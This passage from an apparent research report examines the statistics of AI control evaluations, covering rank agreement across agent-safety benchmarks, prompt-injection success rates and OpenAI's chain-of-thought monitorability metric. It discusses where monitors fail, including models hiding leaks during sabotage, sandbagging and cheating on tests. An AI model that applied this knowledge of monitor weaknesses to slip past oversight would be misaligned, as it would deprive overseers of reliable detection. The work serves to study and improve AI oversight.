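Instead of hiding disagreement in an average, an evaluator can estimate how large it is. A random-effects model, a standard tool for pooling medical trials, treats the observed difference between two control measures in setting j as

lead = μ + uⱼ + eⱼ

where μ is the average lead over all settings of the same general kind, uⱼ is the amount by which setting j departs from it, and eⱼ is sampling error. The standard deviation of the uⱼ, usually written τ, measures how much the lead truly varies between settings.

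Suppose one control measure leads another by 17, 14, 11, 10 and −2 points of safety in five settings. Each lead has a standard error of 4 points, roughly what 200 attack runs per measure would give at a safety of 0.80. The average lead is 10 points and the variance of the five leads is 52.5. Sampling error accounts for 4² = 16 of that. The remaining 36.5 is τ², the estimated variance of the true lead between settings, so τ is about 6 points.

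| Quantity | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead over all such settings | 10 ± 2.78 × √(52.5/5) | 1 to 19 points |
| Lead in one new setting | 10 ± 2.78 × √(36.5 + 52.5/5) | −9 to 29 points |

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five settings give only a rough estimate of the variance. The leading measure is probably better on average, but it could easily be worse in the next setting. A developer with a new workload needs the second interval, which covers a new setting. Reporting only the first, which covers the average, makes the result look far more transferable than it is.

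Unlimited runs in the same five settings would narrow the prediction interval only from ±19 to about ±18 points. Testing 20 settings with the same average and spread would narrow it to about ±13, but no amount of testing could remove the 6-point spread between settings.

The model's result depends on whether it uses differences in failure rates or logarithms of their ratios. With differences, A's average failure rate across the coding and email settings is 4 points higher than B's, which matches the arithmetic mean result. With logarithms of the ratios, A's average failure rate is 0.82 times B's, which matches the geometric mean result.

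It also assumes that the tested settings are like a random sample of those the evaluator wants to predict, and that their differences from the average are roughly normally distributed. Control data probably don't meet the sampling assumption, because researchers build the settings that are practical to build, and settings from one software library may share tools, attacks and judges. Even if the assumption held, five settings would be too few to estimate the spread precisely, since the example is compatible with a τ anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. With two settings, as for A and B, the multiplier rises to 12.7 and the interval around an average disadvantage of 4 points is ±76 points.

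### Linking settings through anchors

A random-effects comparison of two control measures, A and B, requires testing both in every setting. Often, though, one team has tested A in coding and another has tested B in email. An anchor, meaning a model or control measure that both teams run unchanged, can link the two results.

Suppose both teams also ran a standard monitor, which failed against 40% of attacks in coding and 10% in email. The calculation uses the odds of failure, which are the safeguards' failures divided by their successes.

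| | Anchor's odds of failure | Measure's odds of failure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in coding | 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 | 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 | 2.7 times |
| B in email | 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 | 0.03/0.97 = 0.031 | 3.6 times |

B reduces the odds by more, so the link ranks it higher. The link also predicts the two missing results, with B failing 16% of the time in coding and A failing 4% in email. The true rates in the example are 10% and 1%. The predicted winner is right in coding but wrong in email.

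It fails because it assumes that a measure's advantage over the anchor is the same in every setting. A actually reduces the odds by a factor of 2.7 in coding and 11 in email. The teams can't detect this with one anchor, but with two they can check whether the gap between the anchors is the same in both settings.

The comparison also combines the sampling error of four failure rates. If each rate came from 100 attack runs, B's reduction in the odds would be 1.3 times as large as A's, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 5.8.

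The research organisation Epoch AI uses a larger version of this idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on one scale even though they have not all taken the same benchmarks. The index estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope a for each benchmark, from

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Models that have taken several benchmarks serve as anchors for comparing the benchmarks' difficulty. If a model scores well on one benchmark and badly on another, the fit treats the second benchmark as harder. That difficulty estimate then determines how much credit other models get for their scores on that benchmark. The scale's zero point and unit are set by convention.

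A control version of the model would replace capability with the strength of a control measure, and difficulty with how hard a setting is to protect. The formula rises with C on every benchmark, so it implies that a stronger measure is safer in every setting. Measures A and B violate this, and the model could only account for their reversal as noise. That might be correct for email with 100 runs per measure, since failure rates of 1% and 3% are then hard to tell apart, but it would be wrong with thousands of runs.

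The assumption of a single scale has some support for capabilities. Gordienko and colleagues cite evidence that a few underlying dimensions, sometimes little more than one, account for much of the variation in benchmark scores. There is less reason to expect this of safeguards. A monitor that reads code and a rule that blocks outgoing email protect against different attacks, so improving one may not help where the other is needed. Linking is therefore more plausible for successive versions of one monitor than for different kinds of safeguard. Linking also requires shared anchors, which teams that choose their own models and safeguards will not have unless they agree on them beforehand.

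### A table without a total

An evaluator can also publish each setting's results separately, without an overall score. This assumes only that the comparisons within each setting are sound, which evaluators can achieve by matching budgets, attacks and scoring rules.

The table is enough for many decisions. A developer that uses AI for both coding and email can use B for coding and A for email, with failure rates of 10% and 1%. The average of 5.5% is lower than it would be with either measure in both settings. The developer needs an overall ranking only when it has to use one measure in every setting or choose one for an untested setting.

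Readers may still average the columns themselves. Smith argues that people will use single numbers for computer benchmarks whatever the objections, so it is better to give them a good one. For A and B, the most useful number to print under the table is the relative weight at which their ranking changes, which is five times as much weight on email as on coding.

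## Testing whether a ranking carries over to another setting

A developer who picks a control measure for an untested setting assumes that a ranking from other settings will hold there. Evaluators can test this assumption by running the same candidates in several settings and measuring how well the rankings agree. Two studies from 2026 did this with AI models as the candidates.

### Agreement statistics

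Kendall's τ for two rankings is the share of item pairs that appear in the same order in both, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs keep their order. Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. Both statistics range from −1 to 1.

Kendall's W covers any number of rankings at once. Suppose m settings each rank n candidates. The evaluator adds up each candidate's ranks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

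W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if the ranking is the same in every setting. It is 0 for the cycle described earlier, in which the ranking of three measures was B, C, A in coding; A, B, C in email; and C, A, B in research. Each measure's ranks add up to 6, so S is 0.

If research had ranked them B, A, C instead, the totals would be 6 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C, and W would be 0.44. That looks like moderate agreement, but unrelated rankings from three settings would give an average W of 1/3. W is easier to interpret after converting it to the average ρ over all pairs of settings, which without ties is

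average ρ = (mW − 1)/(m − 1)

Here the average ρ is only 0.17.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how often an agent carries out harmful tasks for a user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure how often an agent obeys prompt injections, which are hidden instructions from an attacker. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints under pressure to meet a target. The table shows six of the models. Higher scores mean a model is less safe.

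| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10. W would average 0.25 for four unrelated rankings, and about 94% of such sets would agree at least as well as these did (p = 0.94). Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

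Model rankings agreed much more closely within AgentDojo, which places its tasks in several simulated workspaces. τ ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 between the banking, Slack, travel and office workspaces, so roughly 88% to 96% of model pairs kept their order. The ranking from a fifth workspace agreed less closely with the others (τ of about 0.38), but only five models had completed it.

These results suggest that a ranking carries over to a new environment but not to a new benchmark. However, W was low partly because of which benchmarks the study combined. Ten of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark provided almost no information about their order. Even if the other three benchmarks had agreed perfectly and also put Grok last, W would have reached only 0.83 with the usual correction for ties, and 0.67 without it. Li and colleagues had already chosen InjecAgent's stronger attack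 setting because the basic one gave most models a score close to zero.

The benchmarks also have different targets. A model that refuses a user's harmful request may still obey a hidden instruction in an email. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent share a target, and the ties on InjecAgent make that comparison uninformative. The four workspaces share a target, an attack and a set of scoring rules, so their high agreement is probably close to the most one could expect across different environments.

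Two settings can produce the same ranking but different scores. *Kairos* (2026), which tests defences against hidden instructions, reports that attacks on an undefended GPT-4.1 succeeded 21% of the time in AgentDojo's travel workspace and 89% in Slack. The order of two agents can also change within one benchmark. In the same tests, attacks on another undefended agent succeeded less often than attacks on GPT-4.1 in Slack (40%) but more often in travel (36%).

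### AgentDojo's scores of 1.00

The AgentDojo column lists an attack success rate of 1.00 for three of the strongest models in the study, which would mean that every hidden instruction worked on them, but the column may be reversed. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation for the version that Li and colleagues ran, describes the "security" score as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, then adds "targeted attack success rate" in parentheses, which is the opposite. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus security. If the software already records security as attack success, the subtraction reversed the column, and 1.00 means that no attack succeeded.

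Most other reports fit the reversed reading better. Inspect Evals measured attack success of 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% for GPT-4o, both much older models. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports less than 10% for an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro under AgentDojo's fixed attack. *Kairos* reports an average of 28% for Qwen3.6-35B across four workspaces. Li and colleagues report 76% for Qwen 3.5 35B, which would be 24% if reversed.

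Results from other tests support the same conclusion. *AgentDyn* (2026) reported that a similar attack on its own tasks succeeded 5.0% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

Some evidence points the other way. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which used different attacks, found success rates of 9.5% to 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 but 58% to 59% for GPT-5.4, a range far from both 0% and 100%. If the column were reversed, Llama 4 Maverick would also have an attack success rate of only 8%, although it was by far the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent.

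Li and colleagues say that the three models scored 1.00 because capable agents follow all instructions, including hidden ones. They cite the agreement between workspaces as confirmation. But reversing the scores in every workspace would leave the correlations between workspaces unchanged, so this agreement cannot show whether the scores are reversed. The released files do not include full logs, but rerunning a few cases and reading what the agents did could settle the question.

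Reversing this one column raises W from about 0.19 to 0.56, calculated from the rounded scores with a correction for ties. A W of 0.56 would have a p-value of about 0.01, which is evidence that the benchmarks do agree. The published W of 0.10 may differ from the 0.19 calculated here because of rounding or the treatment of ties.

Much of that agreement would come from Grok, which would then be the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks. The other ten models all tie on InjecAgent, so without Grok only three benchmarks are informative. W across those three would be 0.48, and unrelated rankings would produce a value at least that high about one time in six. Until someone checks the scoring direction, the study is weak evidence either way about agreement between benchmarks.

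### Small panels and shared targets

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, extended this comparison to as many as 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They ran AgentHarm, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, though only five models completed AgentDojo. They also ran R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Their main R-Judge measure is specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly calls harmless, because the benchmark's headline score can reward a model that calls everything unsafe.

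Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The table shows four of them, with higher scores now meaning safer.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Each of the first three models ranks first on a different benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B is the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm but has the lowest specificity on R-Judge. Its AgentHarm score may be partly due to limited capability, since AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

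In an early comparison of seven models, the correlation (ρ) between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64, which suggested that models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least +0.5 or at most −0.5. A study with seven candidates can therefore find strong agreement or a strong trade-off just because of which candidates it included.

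The two benchmarks could still be related, despite the result from the larger panel. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.94 to 0.22 for the seven-model result and −0.45 to 0.48 for the 18-model result. Leaving out each company's models in turn moved the 18-model estimate between −0.22 and 0.39.

Noise from the choice of test items probably explains little of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into random halves and correlated the models' scores on the two halves. After adjustment for full test length, the correlation was 0.99 for R-Judge specificity and 0.96 for AgentHarm. That much noise would lower a true correlation of 0.50 between the two measures only to about 0.49. This check does not cover variation between repeated runs, because the team ran each model only once per benchmark.

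The rule for counting invalid outputs affects some models' scores more than others. Only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 InjecAgent outputs were valid, and its score of 0.32 is the share of those in which it resisted the attack. Its score would be 0.74 if every invalid output counted as safe and 0.12 if every one counted as a successful attack. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.3-70B are 0.42 and 0.26, so which model ranks higher depends on the counting rule.

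Wang and colleagues found much better agreement between two tests of whether a model helps with something harmful. One was AgentHarm, whose tasks require tools, and the other was a set of forbidden requests combined with jailbreaks and sent in a chat. Across 19 models the correlation was +0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97 from resampling whole companies.

This figure, unlike the +0.02, is adjusted for general knowledge. The team removed the part of each ranking that two knowledge tests could predict, then correlated what was left. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with a different target, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, was only +0.13.

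The +0.72 correlation is less certain than its interval indicates, because two models had no usable AgentHarm result. Wang and colleagues tried every combination of scores for these models, and the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But if both models had a safety of 0.90, the interval would run from −0.22 to 0.90.

When many models get the same score on a test, its correlation with another test can understate how much the two agree. An earlier version of the jailbreak test used a single jailbreak, which 11 of 22 models refused every time, and its correlation with AgentHarm was +0.50. Averaging three jailbreaks separated those models and raised the correlation to +0.72. InjecAgent had the same problem in the study by Li and colleagues, where almost every model tied.

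Wang and colleagues did not expect benchmarks with different targets to agree, and they say that disagreement does not make any of them invalid, since they treat validity as a property of a particular use of a score. R-Judge may be a good test of recognising danger and AgentHarm a good test of refusing to cause it, even if the two benchmarks rank models differently. Choosing a model for one purpose by its score on the other would be a mistake. By the same reasoning, a control evaluation about data leaks and one about sabotaged research could both be sound and still rank safeguards in opposite orders.

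### From models to control measures

Both studies rank models, and control measures may behave differently. A model's training stays the same in every environment, but a safeguard often depends on features of the setting. For example, a monitor that looks for suspicious code has little to inspect when the untrusted model is booking flights. Rankings of different kinds of safeguard could therefore carry over less well than the model rankings did between AgentDojo's workspaces (0.76 to 0.92).

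Rankings could carry over better when the safeguards are similar. For example, if inspecting more cases never does harm, a 5% audit budget should be at least as safe as a 1% budget in every setting. A study of only such variants would find high agreement between settings, but that result would be little help in choosing between a monitor and a rule that blocks outgoing email.

*Kairos* comes closer to what developers need because it reports results for the same defences in four AgentDojo workspaces with three agent models, so readers can check whether the defences keep the same ranking. Even an identical ranking throughout would support only a narrow claim, since the workspaces belong to the same benchmark and the defences all address hidden instructions from outsiders, not a hostile model.

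### A design for a carry-over study

The four benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared differ in both environment and target, so their differing results could come from either. A study of control measures could vary the two separately. For example, it could use four environments (code maintenance, server administration, email and data analysis) and test two forbidden outcomes in each, such as leaking data and disabling a security check. That would give eight settings and 28 pairs to compare.

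| What the two settings share | Pairs of settings |
|---|---|
| Environment only | 4 |
| Forbidden outcome only | 12 |
| Neither | 12 |

If rankings agree in the second row but not in the first, they carry over between environments but not between kinds of harm.

The study can estimate agreement more precisely if it includes more control measures. The next table uses the same approximation as the intervals above. Its middle column shows the smallest true correlation between two settings that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting.

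| Control measures | Smallest detectable correlation | 95% interval around an observed 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.12 to 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.73 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 18 | 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.49 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

Eighteen safeguards is a reasonable minimum, and averaging over the 12 pairs in each row would narrow the intervals somewhat. Versions of one safeguard tend to succeed and fail together, so nine kinds of safeguard in two versions each would be more informative than three kinds in six versions. For the same reason, the study should calculate its intervals by resampling whole kinds of safeguard, as Wang and colleagues did with companies.

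The team could rank the measures by their safety at a rescaled usefulness of 0.75 in every setting, then repeat the ranking at a second usefulness level in case the frontiers cross. Every measure should face the same red-team effort. The team could also run a small pilot to check whether the attacks are strong enough to separate the measures, which would avoid the ties that spoiled the InjecAgent comparison.

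Each setting also needs enough attack tasks. Suppose that true safety averages 80% and varies between measures with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of 4 points. Even if the true scores in two settings agreed perfectly, the measured scores would correlate at only about 8²/(8² + 4²) = 0.80. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 2 points and the correlation rises to 0.94. The team can estimate this maximum correlation from its own data by comparing scores on two halves of the tasks in one setting.

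Testing 18 measures in eight settings, with 400 tasks per setting, takes 57,600 attack runs. Monitors that only read finished runs can share the same 3,200 saved runs, which would reduce the total considerably. Measures that interrupt the model or change its actions need their own runs, as do attacks that the red team adapts to each measure.

Evaluators should run the same four baselines in every setting: the untrusted model without safeguards, the trusted model alone, and two standard monitors. The first two show how much room each setting leaves for improvement, and the monitors show whether the gap between two safeguards stays constant across settings. Evaluators should also keep the untrusted and trusted models the same, and repeat a few settings with a second untrusted model to test whether the ranking depends on which one is used.

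The agreement statistic should exclude the two extreme anchors because they can inflate it. W is 0 for the cycle of A, B and C, the three measures a developer might choose between. Adding the trusted model used alone, which is safest everywhere, and the untrusted model without safeguards, if it is least safe everywhere, raises W to 0.80, even though the rankings of A, B and C still show no agreement.

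Statistical significance is also too low a standard. With 18 measures in eight settings, a W of just over 0.20 would be significant at the 5% level, but the average correlation between settings would be only about 0.09. A more useful test is to leave out one setting, choose the best measure from the others, and see how it performs in the setting left out. Applied to the earlier failure rates for A, B and C, with the lowest average as the rule for choosing, the test gives these results:

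| Setting left out | Measure chosen from the other two | Its failure rate | Lowest failure rate available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | 20% | 10% (B) |
| Email | B | 3% | 1% (A) |
| Research | B | 8% | 4% (C) |

On average, the chosen measure fails 5.3 points more often than the best one. A measure picked at random would fail only 3 points more often than the best one, so in this example the developer would do better to ignore the other settings.

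The evidence a study needs depends on its claim. In the table below, a "clear pair" is two measures whose difference exceeds sampling error in both settings.

| Claim | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| A is safer than B in one setting | An interval for the difference in that setting that excludes zero |
| The ranking holds in new environments with the same forbidden outcome | At least 90% of clear pairs keep their order across environments, and the measure chosen without a setting performs close to the best one there |
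| The ranking also holds for new forbidden outcomes | The same result for settings that share neither environment nor outcome |
| Scores share a scale across settings | The gap between the standard monitors stays constant, and the anchors predict scores in a setting left out to within sampling error |

The 90% threshold is a judgement about how often a developer can tolerate choosing the worse measure, and a study should set it before seeing the results. The study should also report how many pairs were too close to count as clear. If most pairs were too close, the data cannot support a ranking, even if all the clear pairs keep their order. Even perfect agreement in rank cannot establish the last claim, because ranks do not show how large the differences are.

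## A metric designed for comparison across environments: OpenAI's monitorability suite

The claim that a score means the same thing in every setting is the hardest of these to support. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) is one serious attempt at such a score. It introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments to measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour. The property may be harmful, such as cheating on a test, or harmless, such as using a particular theorem. The monitor is a second model that reads the first model's actions and answers, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), or both. OpenAI wanted to compare models and monitors, and it also averages the score over environments, which assumes that the score has the same scale in each one.

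To score a monitor, evaluators need to know the right answer, and the suite establishes it in three ways. Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that a grader can check directly. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes the tests, the model must have cheated. Most existing control evaluations work this way. Process evaluations use problems with only a few known solutions, so a model that reaches the correct answer has almost certainly used one of them. Intervention evaluations run the same question with and without a change, such as a hint that the answer is D. If the model picks D more often with the hint, the hint must have caused some of those choices, and the monitor should find signs of this.

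### Why F1 changes with the base rate

Models misbehave at different rates, and a score that varied with those rates would confuse how often a model misbehaves with how easy its misbehaviour is to detect. Guan, Wang and colleagues therefore rejected two standard classifier scores, accuracy and F1, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper that describes the suite. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

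A monitor that raises an alarm on every case has a detection rate of 1. Its precision equals the base rate π, since that is the share of cases in which the alarm happens to be right. Its F1 is therefore

(2 × π × 1)/(π + 1) = 2π/(1 + π)

A monitor that flags every case has an F1 of 0.95 when 90% of cases are harmful, even though it distinguishes nothing. When harmful cases are rare, F1 can be low even for a monitor that distinguishes them well. A monitor that detects 99% of harmful cases and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.99 if half of all cases are harmful, 0.66 if 1% are, and 0.17 if 0.1% are.

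The first problem affects R-Judge. Because 52.7% of its records of agents' actions are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" earns an F1 of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this score beats those of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

### Detection rate times true negative rate

Guan and colleagues instead multiply the detection rate by the true negative rate, the share of harmless cases on which the monitor raises no alarm:

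g-mean² = detection rate × true negative rate

The name refers to the geometric mean of the two rates, which OpenAI squares to penalise failures more heavily. Each rate describes only one class of cases, so their product doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless cases. The monitor that is right on 99% of each class scores 0.98 at every base rate. A monitor that always raises an alarm, or never does, scores 0 because one of its rates is zero. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

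The next table applies both scores to R-Judge, using the rounded results that Wang and colleagues published.

| | Detection rate | True negative rate | F1 | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Llama-3.1-8B and o3-mini have equally good F1 scores, although Llama-3.1-8B labels nearly every record unsafe. GPT-4.1-nano scores far below the baseline of always giving the same answer on F1, but above it on g-mean².

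### Three formulas under one name

The formula above applies only to outcome-property evaluations. In a process evaluation, a model may use a valid method and still get the wrong answer because of an arithmetic slip, so wrong answers are not reliable negative cases. Guan and colleagues therefore set the true negative rate to 1, which makes the score equal to the detection rate. A monitor that always output yes would then get a perfect score, so they also test the monitor on handmade examples where the right answer is no.

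In an intervention evaluation, evaluators cannot tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. It picks the hinted answer in 85% of runs with the hint and 25% without it. The hint raised the rate by 60 points, so it must have caused at least 60/85 = 71% of the hinted answers. The true figure is 80/85 = 94%, but evaluators cannot observe it. They therefore give the monitor full credit for detection if it flags at least 71% of the hinted answers, and proportionally less if it flags fewer. They calculate the true negative rate as the geometric mean of the rates with and without the hint.

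This rule makes the score depend on how often the behaviour occurs without the hint. A monitor that detects 75% of the answers caused by the hint, and flags no others, flags 0.75 × 94% = 71% of the hinted answers, which is just enough for the maximum score. If the questions were open-ended and the model never reached the hinted answer by chance, the same monitor would score 0.75. Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions because the metric is more informative when the behaviour is rare without the hint.

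The three formulas also give different scores to a monitor that has learned nothing.

| Type of evaluation | Coin flip | Alarm on every case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-property | 0.25 | 0 |
| Process | 0.50 | 1 |
| Intervention (the example above) | 0.35 | 0 |

A score of 0.50 is well above chance in an outcome-property environment but no better than chance in a process environment, so the environments do not share a scale. Researchers can still use averages over all three types to compare two models tested on the same evaluations.

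### False alarms, monitors and missing environments

Even within one type of evaluation, very different monitors can get the same score. One that detects 70% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1% scores 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.693. Another that detects 77% with a false alarm rate of 10% scores 0.77 × 0.90, also 0.693. Among 10,000 cases with 10 attacks, the first sends about 100 honest cases to reviewers and the second about 1,000. A team that can review roughly 1% of cases could use only the first. Guan and colleagues note that control researchers commonly report the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, but they left that calibration to future work.

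The score also depends on the monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model whose honest reasoning contains everything the monitor needs but is in French, which the monitor can't read. Most of their results use GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, and they tested only OpenAI models in that role. OpenAI's models may therefore score higher because their writing style is familiar to the monitor.

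*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same metric with a different monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and includes only cases where the intervention changes the output at least 5% of the time, so its scores are not comparable with OpenAI's. It describes monitorability as a property of the evaluated model, independent of the monitor's abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a score calculated from one monitor's answers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines monitorability differently, rating whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer.

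The averages also leave out some environments. An evaluation cannot measure whether a monitor detects cheating if the model hardly ever cheats. When that is true of any model in a figure, Guan and colleagues usually drop the evaluation from that figure for all the models. They warn that averages in different figures may therefore not be comparable. For example, a model that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 in three environments would average 0.70 in a figure that included all three and 0.85 in a figure that left out the third.

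### The correction of April 2026

One evaluation in the suite concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model answers questions about hazardous subjects, and in the intervention runs it is also told that it will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge. The score appeared to fall late in the training of OpenAI's o3. The original paper suggested that this might be noise, because the intervention's average effect had shrunk almost to zero by then. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues traced the decline to how they had selected questions.

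OpenAI's researchers sampled each question several times with the intervention and several times without, and kept every question on which the behaviour was more common with it. A question can pass this filter by chance even if the intervention has no effect on it. With 30 samples of each kind and a behaviour that occurs half the time regardless, 45% of unaffected questions would pass. A monitor that correctly raises no alarm on these questions gets a detection score of 0. As o3's training went on, the intervention affected fewer questions, so these spurious zeros made up a larger share of the scores being averaged.

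Keeping only questions with a large effect would remove most of them. But measuring the effect on the same samples would overstate it, as happens with lucky operating points. An overstated effect raises the minimum share of answers that the monitor has to flag, so its score comes out too low. The remedy is again to split the samples. The new procedure, which Guan and colleagues call a cross-fit filter, has four steps:

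1. Divide each question's samples at random, with 18 of each kind in the first part and 12 of each kind in the second.
2. Keep the question only if the effect in the first part exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
3. Calculate the monitor's score from the second part, provided that the effect there is also positive.
4. Average over the remaining questions, and report nothing if fewer than 10% of the questions qualify.

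The old rule can produce a decline even when the monitor and the model's reasoning stay equally good, as they do in all three rows of this invented example. Every real effect of the intervention is large enough to pass the filter, and the monitor scores 0.90 on questions with a real effect and 0 on all other questions that pass.

| Questions with a real effect (of 100) | Average under the old rule | Average with the cross-fit filter |
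|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.09 | Not reported |

In the real data, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 of training onwards, so the correction removed the later scores. This evaluation could no longer measure o3's monitorability after that point, so the corrected results are not evidence that it held steady.

The filter also discards some real effects. If an intervention raises the rate of a behaviour from 50% to 70%, the question passes the first test only about a quarter of the time. The filter selects questions separately for each model, keeping those on which the intervention visibly changed that model's behaviour, so two models' averages can come from different questions even after the correction.

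### System cards since the correction

OpenAI added results with the new filter to the system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models) for GPT-5.4 and three earlier models. The later cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra also use g-mean² with the cross-fit filter. They plot the score against the length of the chain of thought, because longer reasoning generally gives the monitor more evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its two predecessors show that the test conditions changed between cards.

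| System card | Monitor | Change to the environments | Fewest positive cases for a reported outcome-property score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5 Thinking | Two evaluations withdrawn because of grading problems | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | GPT-5 Thinking | Three environments added | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sabotage environment revised and reported separately | 3 |

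GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in its own card and in Astra's card come from different monitors, so readers cannot combine the curves from the three cards into one trend over time. Only comparisons between models within the same card are sound.

A monitorability score can fall because the monitor makes mistakes or because the model's reasoning doesn't show what influenced its answer. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI examined one decline of each kind, both on health questions. In the first, the monitor mistook an answer that the model had merely considered for the answer it chose. In the second, patients' own diagnoses influenced the model's answers without appearing as evidence in its reasoning.

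The GPT-5.6 card reports a decline with another cause in a new environment, which tests whether a monitor notices when a model promises to keep working after the conversation ends, something the model cannot do. GPT-5.6 Sol made such promises much less often than GPT-5.5, leaving only two to five positive cases per data point, and these were unusually hard to detect. OpenAI calls the apparent decline highly uncertain and adds that error bars from resampling can be misleadingly small when the monitor detects none of the cases, since resampling a set of misses yields only misses. The Wilson interval for no detections in five cases runs from 0% to 43%.

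A larger sample would not remove this problem, because g-mean² is independent of the base rate only if the mix of misbehaviour stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves blatantly 80 times and subtly 20 times. The monitor catches 90% of the blatant cases and 30% of the subtle ones, or 78 of the 100 in total. The next version stops the blatant misbehaviour but still misbehaves subtly 20 times. The detection rate drops from 0.78 to 0.30 and g-mean² falls too, even though the number of undetected cases has fallen from 22 to 14.

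In Astra's card, OpenAI reports a decline in monitorability that it considers real. Astra scores lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, whether the monitor sees only the chain of thought or everything. When the monitor sees only the chain of thought, the gap narrows as the reasoning gets longer. The gap looks especially large when both models run at medium reasoning effort, because Astra then writes much less than Sol. Comparing the models at equal length shows how informative their reasoning is for its size, while comparing them at equal effort is closer to the choice a developer makes when setting up the model.

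Astra scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor sees only actions and answers. OpenAI read the underlying cases and concluded that some of these gains were not real improvements, which the scores alone could not show. In one sabotage environment, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding a leak, though it was no less intent on hiding it. In another environment, most of the gap came from two GPT-5.6 Sol cases that the monitor missed.

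### Uses and limits for control evaluations

Several of these practices would improve safety–usefulness results. Control evaluators already separate attack runs from honest ones, which keeps the base rate out of both scores. They could also set a minimum number of cases, though three is very low. If a monitor catches all three, the Wilson interval for its detection rate still runs from 44% to 100%.

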